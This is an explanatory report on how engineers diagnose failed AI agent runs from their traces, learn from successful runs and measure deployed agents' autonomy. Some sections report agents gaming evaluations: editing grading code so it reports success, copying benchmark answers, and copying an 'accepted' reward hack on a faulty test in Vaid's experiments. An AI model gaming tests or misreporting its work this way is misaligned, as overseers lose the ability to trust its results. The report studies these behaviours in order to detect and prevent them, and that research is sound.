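Later experiments had better results, but diagnosis is still far from reliable. On TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues let a model search the trace and open individual steps. It identified the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Runs in the two multi-agent systems averaged 20 to 30 model calls, so a random guess would rarely find the right step. For these results, the model had the correct answer to the task, which is unavailable in most live work. Without it, the model found the right step in 26.1% of runs.

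In the most recent test on these runs, in August 2026, Zhu and Pu gave 218 of them to five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models named the right step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases. Zhu and Pu had cut each recorded request to 3,000 characters by removing the middle, which removed some of the evidence, so the low scores don't show that newer models are worse. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did much better on Zhu and Pu's artificial traces, where each found the planted fault 97.2% of the time. But those faults all worked in much the same way, and the trace listed the correct reference beside the wrong one. Stronger models have come out since and may do better on natural failures.

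Operators can still learn something from unreliable diagnoses by totaling them across runs. In the part of Who&When that came from a single system, all three methods using GPT-4o correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures, although they were often wrong about individual runs. That may be enough to decide which agent to repair first. Totals are less trustworthy when the mistakes are in the same direction, as when *TrajAudit* mostly chose steps that were too late.

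### One diagnosis from start to finish

The program that Barke and colleagues built, also called AgentRx, first checks the trace for contradictions to help a model find the error. In one of their examples, an agent in an online clothes shop looks up a product and reports 11 available T-shirt options. The other details here are invented.

**1. Normalise the trace.** Agents store their logs in different formats, so the program converts each one into the same list of steps:

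```
step  component  event
1     customer   asks how many T-shirt options are in stock
2     agent      calls get_product_details for T-shirts
3     tool       returns 12 options, 10 of them marked available
4     agent      reports 11 available options
5     agent      ends the conversation
```

**2. Write the checks.** A model writes some checks from the tool descriptions and the shop's policy, and others from the task and the steps so far. Each check has a condition that determines when it applies.

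**3. Run the checks.** Ordinary code handles those that compare numbers or fields, and a model handles those that depend on meaning:

| Check | Based on | Applies when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product number has a valid format | Tool description | The agent looks up a product | Passed at step 2 |
| The customer has confirmed the change | Shop policy | The agent changes an order | Did not apply |
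| The number reported matches the tool's result | Earlier steps | The agent reports a number of options | Failed at step 4: 11 reported, 10 in the result |

**4. A second model, the judge, names the step that caused the failure.** It reads the trace, the failed checks with their evidence, and the checklist of categories. It may ignore a failed check that did not matter. In this example, it would name step 4 and the category "misinterpretation of tool output".

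Barke and colleagues compared this program with a plain judge, the same model (GPT-5) reading only the trace and the definitions of the categories:

| Runs | Number | Median steps | Plain judge | Best version of AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud incidents | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks from MAST and Who&When | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

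The percentages are the share of runs in which each method named the labelled step. In total, that is about 95 correct answers out of 170 instead of 83. This gain is modest and probably somewhat overstated, because the last column takes the best of several versions for each kind of task. For cloud incidents, the best version used the checklist without any of the checks. Every version had high accuracy on these incidents, partly because the runs were so short that a random guess would often be right.

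The plain judge costs about 5 cents per run, and a cheaper version of AgentRx, which writes all its checks at once, costs about 18 cents. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per run. At those prices, an operator can afford to have a model suggest which step caused each failure and have an engineer confirm the suggestions that matter.

The checks can also mislead the judge. In one run, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned the rest of its work around the file. AgentRx blamed a content filter that did block the run at step 51, long after the agent's mistake had doomed it. In another run, a database query failed because of a fault in the service that received it, but most of the failed checks concerned how the agent had called the service, which pointed the judge towards the agent as the cause.

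A check also can't catch a mistake unless something in the trace contradicts it. In the certificate run, nothing the agent read mentioned web-2, so every check based on earlier steps would have passed. Only a written policy, such as "ask the load balancer which servers are in use", would have let the program flag a violation.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) groups AgentRx with AgentDebug because both analyse the steps of a run to locate errors or guide corrective feedback to the agent. ProbeAgent tests an explanation by writing new tasks. For example, an agent might analyse some data but never save the result as a file. If it tends to stop once the calculation is done, it should also fail to save the result of a database query. If the file was missing because the disk write failed, both the repair and the prediction would be different.

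### Where an error appears and where the run was lost

The error in the certificate run appeared on the sixth day, when visitors saw a security warning. The agent had several chances during the run to prevent the error, and researchers disagree about which missed chance to call the cause.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues call a mistake *decisive* if correcting it, and letting the run continue properly from there, would turn failure into success. If a run has several decisive mistakes, they choose the earliest. In the certificate run this would be step 1, where the agent could have queried the load balancer instead of reading servers.txt. Someone who doesn't consider reading the file a mistake would choose step 4, where the agent copied the certificate to only one server.

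Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later step was supposed to catch the error, the run could still be saved until that step missed it. They would therefore probably choose step 6, the check that reached only web-1. Each answer suggests a sensible repair (a better source for the list of servers, or a check of every server), but a model that gave one answer would score zero if it were graded against the other.

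This affects real labels too. Barke and colleagues found a run in Who&When where the labelled step was an error the agents had recovered from by switching to a different tool. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path.

All these definitions depend on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and a trace records only what did happen. Most methods have a model imagine the alternative. For example, the judge in *DeFA* considers whether a correct action was available at each suspicious step and whether it would have saved the run. *Replay from a checkpoint* tests this directly:

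1. Restore everything as it was just before the suspected step, including the agent's messages, files and databases.
2. Replace the suspected action with a correct one.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, and record whether it succeeds.
4. Do the same without the correction, as a comparison.
5. Repeat both versions many times.

The repeats are necessary because the agent may act differently each time. If it succeeds in 40% of replays without any correction, a useless correction tested in a single replay would appear to work 40% of the time. Even ten replays of each version may not be enough. If nine succeeded with the correction and four without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. With 20 replays of each version and the same success rates, that falls to about 0.2%. An engineer would need nearly 100 replays of each version to have an 80% chance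 of detecting a smaller improvement, from 40% to 60%.

Engineers can also replay a run without knowing the correct action. They restart the agent after each step and look for a point where its chance of success drops. For the certificate run, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Restart | Successes in 100 replays |
|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 80 |
| After step 1 (read servers.txt) | 45 |
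| After step 3 (requested the certificate) | 44 |
| After step 4 (copied it to web-1) | 20 |
| After step 6 (checked the site) | 2 |

The difference between 45 and 44 is not meaningful, because each figure is accurate only to within about ten points. The other three drops are real, and they suggest that no single step caused the failure, so a label that names one step would be incomplete. Reading the file made failure more likely, acting on it made failure more likely still, and the check removed almost all the remaining chance of noticing the problem.

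Using this method, Shen and colleagues found that the agent could still succeed about as often after most of the steps AI judges had blamed, though those steps may well have contained mistakes.

Chen and colleagues used replay to improve a model's diagnosis. The model picked candidate steps from the trace, then reran the system from those points to test them. Its accuracy at identifying the faulty step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more correct answers in 220 runs. Most of these tests replayed only a single step, so longer and repeated replays might help more. The score measures agreement with human labels, so if a replay showed that a label was wrong, the model's correct answer would be counted as an error.

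Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by causing the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept only those that then failed, so they know which step they changed. But because the agent's behaviour varies, some of these runs may have failed for other reasons. If the agent would fail in 10% of continuations anyway, 1,000 harmless insertions would produce about 100 failures, each with a false label. Replaying the same runs without the inserted error would show how common this is.

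Replay is often difficult in live systems. An engineer needs a stand-in for any outside service the agent contacted, or the replay might send an email or a payment again. The provider may also have withdrawn the original model version. Replay is most practical for coding agents, which mostly work on files that an engineer can copy.

### What a fuller trace adds

Few experiments have changed the contents of the log while keeping the runs and the labels the same. These are the most direct evidence on whether it is worth recording more. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the TraceElephant records and had a model diagnose the failures again:

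| Trace contains | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
| Only the agents' outputs | 54% | 17% |

The agents' inputs mattered most for finding the step that caused the failure. They include the instructions each agent received, the messages it could see and the tool results the scaffold put in its prompt. With only the outputs, an engineer can see that an agent gave a wrong answer, but not whether another agent had passed it a wrong fact. Chen and colleagues also reexamined Who&When, which contains only outputs. They concluded that developers could not reliably identify the cause from the log in at least 21% of its failures.

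In Zhu and Pu's tests with planted faults, models could no longer find the faulty step once its content was removed. The same happened with natural failures. When Zhu and Pu removed the content from the TraceElephant records and left only the names, order and status of the steps, all five models scored zero.

More data did not always help, though. Zhu and Pu removed seven kinds of information from their artificial traces, one at a time. Removing the link between a reference and the record it pointed to reduced accuracy by 19 to 80 percentage points, depending on the model. But four of the five models did as well or better without the details of tool calls and changes of state. Zhu and Pu suggest that these details, which described the consequences of the fault, draw a model's attention to later steps. The result supports giving a model selected parts of the trace first, with the rest available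 if needed. It is not a reason to stop recording tool calls, because a separate field in these traces contained the faulty choice.

None of these experiments removed only the chain of thought, so they don't show how much it contributes to a diagnosis. Chen and colleagues argue that it matters less than the inputs. The logs in Who&When sometimes include pieces of reasoning, and models still did about as badly on them as on TraceElephant traces with the inputs removed. This comparison is indirect because the two sets of runs are different. A direct test would be easy to do by giving a model the same traces with and without the reasoning.

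An incomplete log can also lead to a confident wrong answer. Zhu and Pu tested this with their paired traces by hiding everything that distinguished the two faults. The correct response was to say that the evidence was insufficient, and the instructions allowed for it. When the log contained very little, no model named a step. When it contained as much as possible without distinguishing the two faults, models often did:

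| Model | Named a step anyway | After instructions to rule out alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

The stricter instructions made some models too cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer 34.0% of the cases it could have solved, up from 24.3%. An operator is probably still better off with the stricter instructions, because an engineer who gets no answer keeps looking, but a false answer may lead them to repair the wrong thing. Operators would also benefit from testing a model on a few deliberately incomplete traces before trusting its diagnoses.

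None of the experiments in this section was a user study of debugging tools, so they do not show whether better records help engineers as well as models. They did not give some engineers a full trace and others a basic log, or time them with and without a diagnostic tool. The human evidence comes from annotators, who had as much time and information as the researchers could give them. *Annotrace* (2026) notes that popular trace viewers were not designed for marking steps in a structured way, and offers a tool in which a model proposes labels for people to review. It is still unknown whether such proposals save engineers time or mislead them.

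### What the tests leave out

In almost all of these tests, the model knows from the start that the run failed. A live operator usually does not, and mistakes are common in successful runs too. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to both kinds of run. The label "incorrect verification", which means that an agent approved a wrong result, showed the largest gap between them:

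| Model running the agent | Failed runs with the label | Successful runs with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

For Gemini 3 Flash, the label was nearly five times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, which makes it a useful warning. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was less than twice as common, and half of the successful runs had it, so it is much weaker evidence of why a run failed.

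Some failures have no faulty step. Wang, Pei and colleagues point out that trouble can start before the first step, when the scaffold chooses the tools and agents for a task, or after the last one, when a program accepts unfinished work. A method that must always name a step will name one even in these cases. Judges can also disagree on the type of failure. When *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three more models the same final responses and correct answers, the models disagreed on why the runs had failed.

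Most of the tasks are also unlike infrastructure work. They are largely web research, customer service simulations and bug fixes in test copies of software, where an error does no harm and a program can check the answer. The 42 cloud incident runs in Barke and colleagues' collection are closest to an operator's situation. In these, Microsoft's agents followed troubleshooting guides for recurring problems in live services. The high accuracy on these runs is encouraging, but they had a median of three steps, each already matched to a written guide. That is a much easier case than a run in which an agent chooses its own path through a production system.

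## Experiments on learning from successful runs

An engineer can learn from a successful run without finding a faulty step, but someone must first establish that the run succeeded. In most experiments, a program does this by checking the final result, for example by running tests on the agent's code. Runs that pass become examples for people to study and agents to copy, so a weak check can let bad habits into those examples.

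### What a passing score can hide

For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs from benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and compared their findings with reports from organisations that test AI models. Agents often passed without using the skill the designers wanted to measure. Some coding agents found a bug's fix in the project's version history. Some web research agents copied the benchmark's answers from the internet. Other agents edited the evaluation code so that it reported success.

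An agent can also pass a test while causing harm or doing poor work. For example, it may reach the right result after skipping a confirmation that the rules required. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an evaluation organisation, that maintainers would reject nearly half of the code changes that pass SWE-bench, a widely used test in which agents fix real bugs.

Failing scores can be wrong too. Kirgis and colleagues examined the 50 tasks of τ-Bench Airline, which simulates an airline's customer service, and found faults in 25 of them. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's written policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Across 13 models, the average share of tasks solved in all five attempts was 20.8% on the full benchmark and 40.0% without the faulty tasks, so the models consistently solved only about 1.6%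 of the faulty ones. The researchers began with tasks that nearly every agent had failed, which may exaggerate the rise in scores, but a team at Amazon had separately flagged 20 of the 25. Anyone who compared successes with failures on the original benchmark would have looked for the agent's mistake in many runs where it had followed the rules.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading logs is necessary even if designers build better benchmarks, because nobody can foresee every shortcut, especially as agents improve. They also argue that the outcome is not all that matters, because a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut may not work there. This is convincing for anyone who wants to reuse a method, since an agent that copied a fix from the version history has not shown that it can repair a bug nobody has fixed yet.

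The most practical objection is that reading logs at scale requires AI judges, which make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues argue that recognising a specific behaviour in a trace is much easier than performing the task, but their results only partly support this. Two AI judges caught 23 and 24 of the 25 faulty airline tasks, but also flagged 12 and 9 of the 25 sound ones. A person would still have to check the judges' selections before using them as examples.

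Even a run that passes honestly can be a poor example. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, scored 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 SWE-bench tasks. Their program labels each step as exploring, implementing, verifying or organising. It merges several other passing runs of the same task into a branching map of routes that worked, then scores a run on how well it matches the map and how orderly it is. They called the 122 runs below a fixed cut-off (10.7%) "Lucky Passes":

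| What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Tried similar things repeatedly until something worked | 42 |
| Made a partial fix that the tests were too weak to reject | 41 |
| Made a short fix and never checked it | 19 |
| Took an unusual but valid route | 15 |
| Explored far more than necessary | 5 |

The 15 valid routes were not luck, so 9.4% is a fairer figure. The share also depends on where the researchers set the cut-off. More seriously, the map consists of passing runs, so a shortcut that most of them share would look like good practice. *AgentLens* can identify a messy success, but a better check of the result is still necessary.

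### Why failed runs look longer

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs of three coding agents. Failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. The researchers suggested that operators could save money by stopping runs that seemed likely to fail.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, repeated the comparison on 9,374 runs by 19 agents, each of which attempted nearly all of the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failures were again longer than its successes, by 14% to 112%. But the result reversed when they compared different agents on the same task. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 63% of these tasks.

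Both results can be true because hard tasks take more steps and fail more often. An invented example with two tasks shows how:

| | Successful runs | Average steps | Failed runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 90 | 22 | 10 | 20 |
| Hard task | 10 | 66 | 90 | 60 |
| Both together | 100 | 26.4 | 100 | 56 |

On each task, successful runs are 10% longer than failed ones, but in the combined data failed runs are more than twice as long as successful ones. Successes are short in the combined data because many of them come from easy tasks, so an operator would be wrong to conclude from it that agents should be told to finish quickly.

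When different agents attempt the same task, the ones that succeed may simply be better agents, so the cleanest comparison uses many attempts by the same agent at the same task. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) had 147,002 such runs, from four combinations of model and scaffold. They trained several programs to predict success from the first 20,000 tokens of a run, using the text itself or counts of files read, repeated commands, errors, edits and tests.

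The experiment measured the chance that a program would score a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing would give 0.50. In the largest set of runs, the counts scored 0.61 when the two runs could come from different tasks, but about 0.50 when both came from the same task. A version trained only on same-task comparisons also scored 0.50, across 38,447 pairs. By 40,000 tokens the figure had risen only to 0.54. The programs could partly distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, but early in a run they could not predict which attempt would succeed.

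Srinivasan and colleagues tested acting on such predictions by stopping the lowest-scoring half of the runs and restarting them, with a limit of 75,000 tokens per task. In all four settings, this solved fewer tasks than letting every run continue. In the worst case, the share of tasks solved fell from 28.7% to 20.7%, because a new attempt had fewer tokens left and the old one might have succeeded. The most capable predictor they tried was a small model that read at most 4,096 tokens, so a stronger model with the full trace might find signs that these predictors missed.

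### Reading first, editing later

The order of an agent's work seems a more promising sign of success than its length. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the later an agent made its first edit, the more tasks it tended to solve, with a correlation of 0.68 across their 19 agents (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing tended to solve fewer tasks, with a correlation of −0.78. The share of steps spent on testing had a correlation of 0.50 with success, but with only 19 agents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.78.

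These correlations compare different agents rather than runs of the same agent. Each agent kept roughly the same habits on simple and complex tasks, so a strong model that happens to read first would produce the same pattern even if reading first didn't improve its results. One agent solved 78% of the tasks while spending almost no steps on testing. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could flag runs that start editing too early. Srinivasan and colleagues' results count against this, because their programs had access to the number of edits and still could not separate good attempts from bad ones on the same task. Reading first may still be good advice, but the correlations alone do not establish it.

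*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), an analysis of 143,209 runs, found that agents with nearly identical success rates could have consistently different workflows. A step that appears in every successful run of one agent may therefore be specific to its model and unnecessary for other agents to succeed.

Repeated actions are also hard to interpret. In Sahoo and colleagues' study, each episode of blind retrying wasted 11.4 steps in Lucky Passes and 2.7 in the best runs. But their score penalises retries, so runs with wasteful retries were more likely to be classed as lucky. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this circularity by comparing runs that solved the task with runs that didn't. When agents wrote their own test files, they ran them an average of 6.45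 times in failed runs and 4.82 times in successful ones. This difference could also arise because the failed runs involved harder tasks.

### Changing the habit

Chen, Peng and colleagues tested directly whether one habit, writing new test files, helps agents succeed. In the ordinary runs of one model, DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, the habit looked very valuable:

| | Runs | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
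| Wrote a new test file | 442 | 277 | 62.7% |
| Wrote none | 58 | 23 | 39.7% |

They then changed the instructions for four models and compared the results with earlier runs on the same 500 tasks:

| Model | New instruction | Runs that changed as asked | Tasks solved | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
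| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant. If new test files had caused the whole 23-point difference for DeepSeek, removing them from 74.6% of the runs would have lowered its success rate by about 17 points. The rate fell by 1.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 5.8 to a rise of 2.2. So most of the original difference must have had another cause, such as easier tasks.

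Writing tests may still help slightly, since both models that stopped writing them solved slightly fewer tasks. The agents could also still run each project's existing tests, so the experiment does not show that testing is useless. Chen, Peng and colleagues ran each task only once per instruction, and some of the earlier runs used a different version of the scaffold, so they do not attribute the differences to the instructions alone. But an operator who had required agents to write tests because they did so in successful runs would probably have paid for many extra tokens and gained little.

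### Turning successful runs into guidance

Suppose the web shop's operator wants to use the forty certificate renewals to improve the next one. The process has five steps:

1. **Select runs.** The operator connects to every server to see which renewals worked, and keeps comparable failures as a baseline.
2. **Extract the procedure.** An engineer or an AI model looks for steps that the successful runs share and the failed ones lack. It replaces details such as "web-1" with general terms such as "each server in use".
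3. **Store it.** The lesson goes into a library with its conditions and its evidence.
4. **Retrieve it.** When a new task arrives, a program searches the library for similar tasks and adds the best matches to the agent's prompt.
5. **Measure the change.** The operator gives the lesson to a random half of new runs and compares the results.

The stored lesson might look like this:

```
lesson      Ask the load balancer which servers are in use.
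            Copy the certificate to each one, then check each one.
applies to  web servers behind the load balancer
evidence    14 runs that asked the load balancer: all worked
            26 runs that read servers.txt: 9 missed a server
versions    agent instructions 17, load balancer software 4.2
review      after any network change, or in 90 days
```

After bad runs are removed, the choice among the remaining successes still matters, because choosing the shortest would favour easy tasks. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) trained a model on successful runs. Training on the longest quarter of the runs improved results on SWE-bench much more than training on the same number from the shortest quarter. Training changes the model itself, so guidance in a prompt may not work the same way, but the result is a reason to include successes on hard tasks.

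*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) was an early and influential system of this kind, for agents that use websites. A model reads past runs and writes short workflows, such as how to find a place on a map by its name, with placeholders for the details. Later workflows can build on earlier ones. When no labelled examples are available, a second model judges which runs succeeded, and the first model writes workflows only from those. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on websites built to resemble real ones, the agent solved 35.5% of tasks, compared with 23.5% for the main baseline without workflows. An agent with expert-written workflows for the same sites solved 33.0%.

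*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores short written strategies instead of sequences of actions, and draws them from failures as well as successes. A model judges its own runs without seeing the correct answers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of WebArena tasks solved rose from 40.5% without memory to 48.8%.

The same researchers tested successes alone against successes plus failures, on 187 shopping tasks. Without any memory, the agent solved 39.0% of them. With memory, it did as follows:

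| What the memory stores | From successes only | From successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Whole past runs | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| Workflows | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Written strategies | 46.5% | 49.7% |

Failures seem to help when a model turns them into a warning, and may hurt when it turns them into a procedure to follow. This is plausible, but adding failures led to just six more completed tasks out of 187 with written strategies and four fewer with workflows, and differences that small can easily arise by chance. The form of the memory may matter more than whether it includes failures, since whole past runs barely improved on having no memory.

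*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens as the guidance grows. A model that rewrites all of it after each task can lose most of what it has learned. In one example, a rewrite cut the guidance from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the agent's 63.7% with no guidance. The paper's system instead keeps the guidance as separate entries. One model attempts the task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third proposes small additions or changes, which ordinary code merges into the list. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, this raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.4%. The score still reached 57.2% without correct answers to learn from, because the agent could tell from the apps' errors when something had not worked. Where such feedback was unreliable, misleading lessons could make results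 worse.

By 2026 many developers stored procedures as *skills*, packages of instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that a model may carry out a long procedure differently each time if it has to work it out afresh, whereas a skill gives it tested parts to combine. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for deriving such guidance from traces, in which a model compares successful and failed runs step by step, finds where their actions and reasoning diverge, and lists what to do and what to avoid. This comparison is sounder than a summary of successes, provided the runs come from the same task, but it still produces only hypotheses, because a model can always find some difference between two runs.

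### How agents copy an accepted cheat

A library of successful runs can spread bad methods as efficiently as good ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong visible test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code and failing, or by stopping to report the faulty test. Those that cheated made the faulty test pass, usually by returning the wrong answer it required.

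Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. The share that cheated was 4% when the file contained only honest work and 94% when it contained a cheat labelled "accepted". The agents wrote their own code instead of pasting their teammate's, so a search for duplicated code would not have detected that they copied the cheat.

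Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented copying. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw those submissions still cheated. These agents had seen working code in the record that passed the test, however it was labeled.

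Vaid also tested whether the habit carried over to a new problem. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. The test with notes is the closest of the experiments to a library of lessons, and its result is more reassuring. However, a library of whole successful runs would be much more like the shared file than the notes.

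The 94% figure doesn't predict how often agents would cheat in ordinary work, because no honest solution to these problems could pass the tests, whereas most real tasks have one that can. Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Not every model from the same developer behaves this way. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

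The most useful finding for operators is that the timing of a warning matters. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat about a cheat that had no label, 20% of agents cheated. When the cheat had already been accepted in the record, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests and making sure that warnings arrive before acceptance.

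An operator has good reason to remove a rejected cheat from the record altogether, although the experiments did not test this. The operator can still pass on lessons from failures, such as "Report a test that contradicts the task", without showing agents working code for the forbidden method. The full trace should stay in a separate store that investigators can read but agents can't access.

### Stale and over-general lessons

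A lesson that is correct when stored can become wrong later. Every successful renewal would have strengthened the case for relying on servers.txt, until the company added web-2. Querying the load balancer is better advice, but it can be too general. A mail server may use a certificate without being behind the load balancer, and an agent that followed this advice would miss it.

This is why the stored lesson above has conditions, versions and a review date. When one of the versions changes, a program can suspend the lesson until someone retests it. Each lesson should also link to the runs that support it, so that if one of those runs turns out to have failed, the operator can find and withdraw everything that depended on it. It also helps to wait before taking lessons from a run, because a system that learned from the certificate run on the same day would have stored that run's mistake as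 a success.

Once every agent receives the same lesson, nearly every successful run will follow it whether or not it helps, so the operator can no longer measure its effect. To avoid this, the operator can keep withholding the lesson from a small random share of low-risk runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 80% to 90%, an operator needs about 200 runs with the lesson and 200 without it. A company that renews forty certificates a year would take ten years to collect that many. It would do better to rehearse renewals on a copy of its online shop, including a server missing from the usual list.

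## What has been measured on agents in use

A company that uses an agent to renew forty certificates a year has too few runs to measure much, but the companies that sell agents can count millions of actions. Their figures depend on who was using the agent, what they were using it for, and how much the observer could see.

### How much freedom users give an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and on its public API, which other companies' software uses to call its models. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. In the API data, it could see the tool calls of thousands of customers but could not reliably tell which calls belonged to the same run.

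Anthropic measured how long each *turn* lasted in Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. One run can contain several turns.

| Measure | Population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of a turn | All interactive Claude Code sessions | About 45 seconds |
| Length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds | The same | Under 25 minutes in late September 2025, over 45 in early January 2026 |
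| Sessions in which the user approved all actions automatically | Claude Code users who joined after 19 September 2025 | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | The same | 5% for users with about ten sessions, about 9% for experienced users |
| Tool calls with at least one apparent safeguard | Random sample of 998,481 API calls | 80% |
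| Tool calls with a person apparently involved | The same | 73% |
| Tool calls that appeared irreversible | The same | 0.8% |

The longest turns lengthened steadily, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed along with better models. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

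New users alone could produce such a decline. Suppose that 1,000 of a million turns last longer than 45 minutes, and that new users then add another million turns, none of them over 45 minutes. The same 1,000 turns are now 0.05% of the total, so the length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds has fallen below 45 minutes, even though existing users behave as before.

Experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the figures compare people with different amounts of experience, and the most experienced were unusually heavy users. Anyone who joined after 19 September and reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February must have averaged about five a day. They may have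 preferred automatic approval from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent that has made no error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. An operator who counts interruptions should therefore record the reason for each one.

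Claude Code also stopped by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, in 35% of its stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. The study doesn't show whether Claude Code stopped at the right moments.

The low share of irreversible actions is a share of tool calls, and the share of runs that include one could be much higher. If a run averages 50 calls, 1,000 runs contain 50,000 calls, of which 400 are irreversible. If each of these came from a different run, 40% of runs would include an irreversible action. If each affected run had ten of them, 4% would. Anthropic could not tell which is closer to the truth, because it could not group the calls into runs.

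Claude, an AI model, assessed safeguards, human involvement and reversibility. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying data, though they checked the method on internal data where possible. Claude sometimes labelled calls as involving a person when none was involved, so the true share of calls with human involvement is probably below 73%. People seemed to be involved less often on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on minimal ones (87%), perhaps because nobody can approve every step of a long task.

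Anthropic also could not see what happened to an action after the call. A customer's staff might review it later, or it might be part of a simulation. Several groups of actions that Claude rated riskiest appeared to be security tests. The count of irreversible actions would also leave out some real damage. In the earlier example, lowering the production database's connection limit was easy to undo, but it still stopped customers from checking out.

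### Success rates by kind of task

Anthropic's API study measured what agents were allowed to do, but not whether they did it well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports success rates from January to July for the coding agents that OpenAI's research staff use. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

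The September results exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If, for example, a fifth of all outcomes were uncertain and agents succeeded in 46% of the rest, the success rate across all tasks could be from 37% to 57%. Anyone who publishes such a rate should also publish the share of tasks left out.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents completed tasks entirely on their own:

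| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
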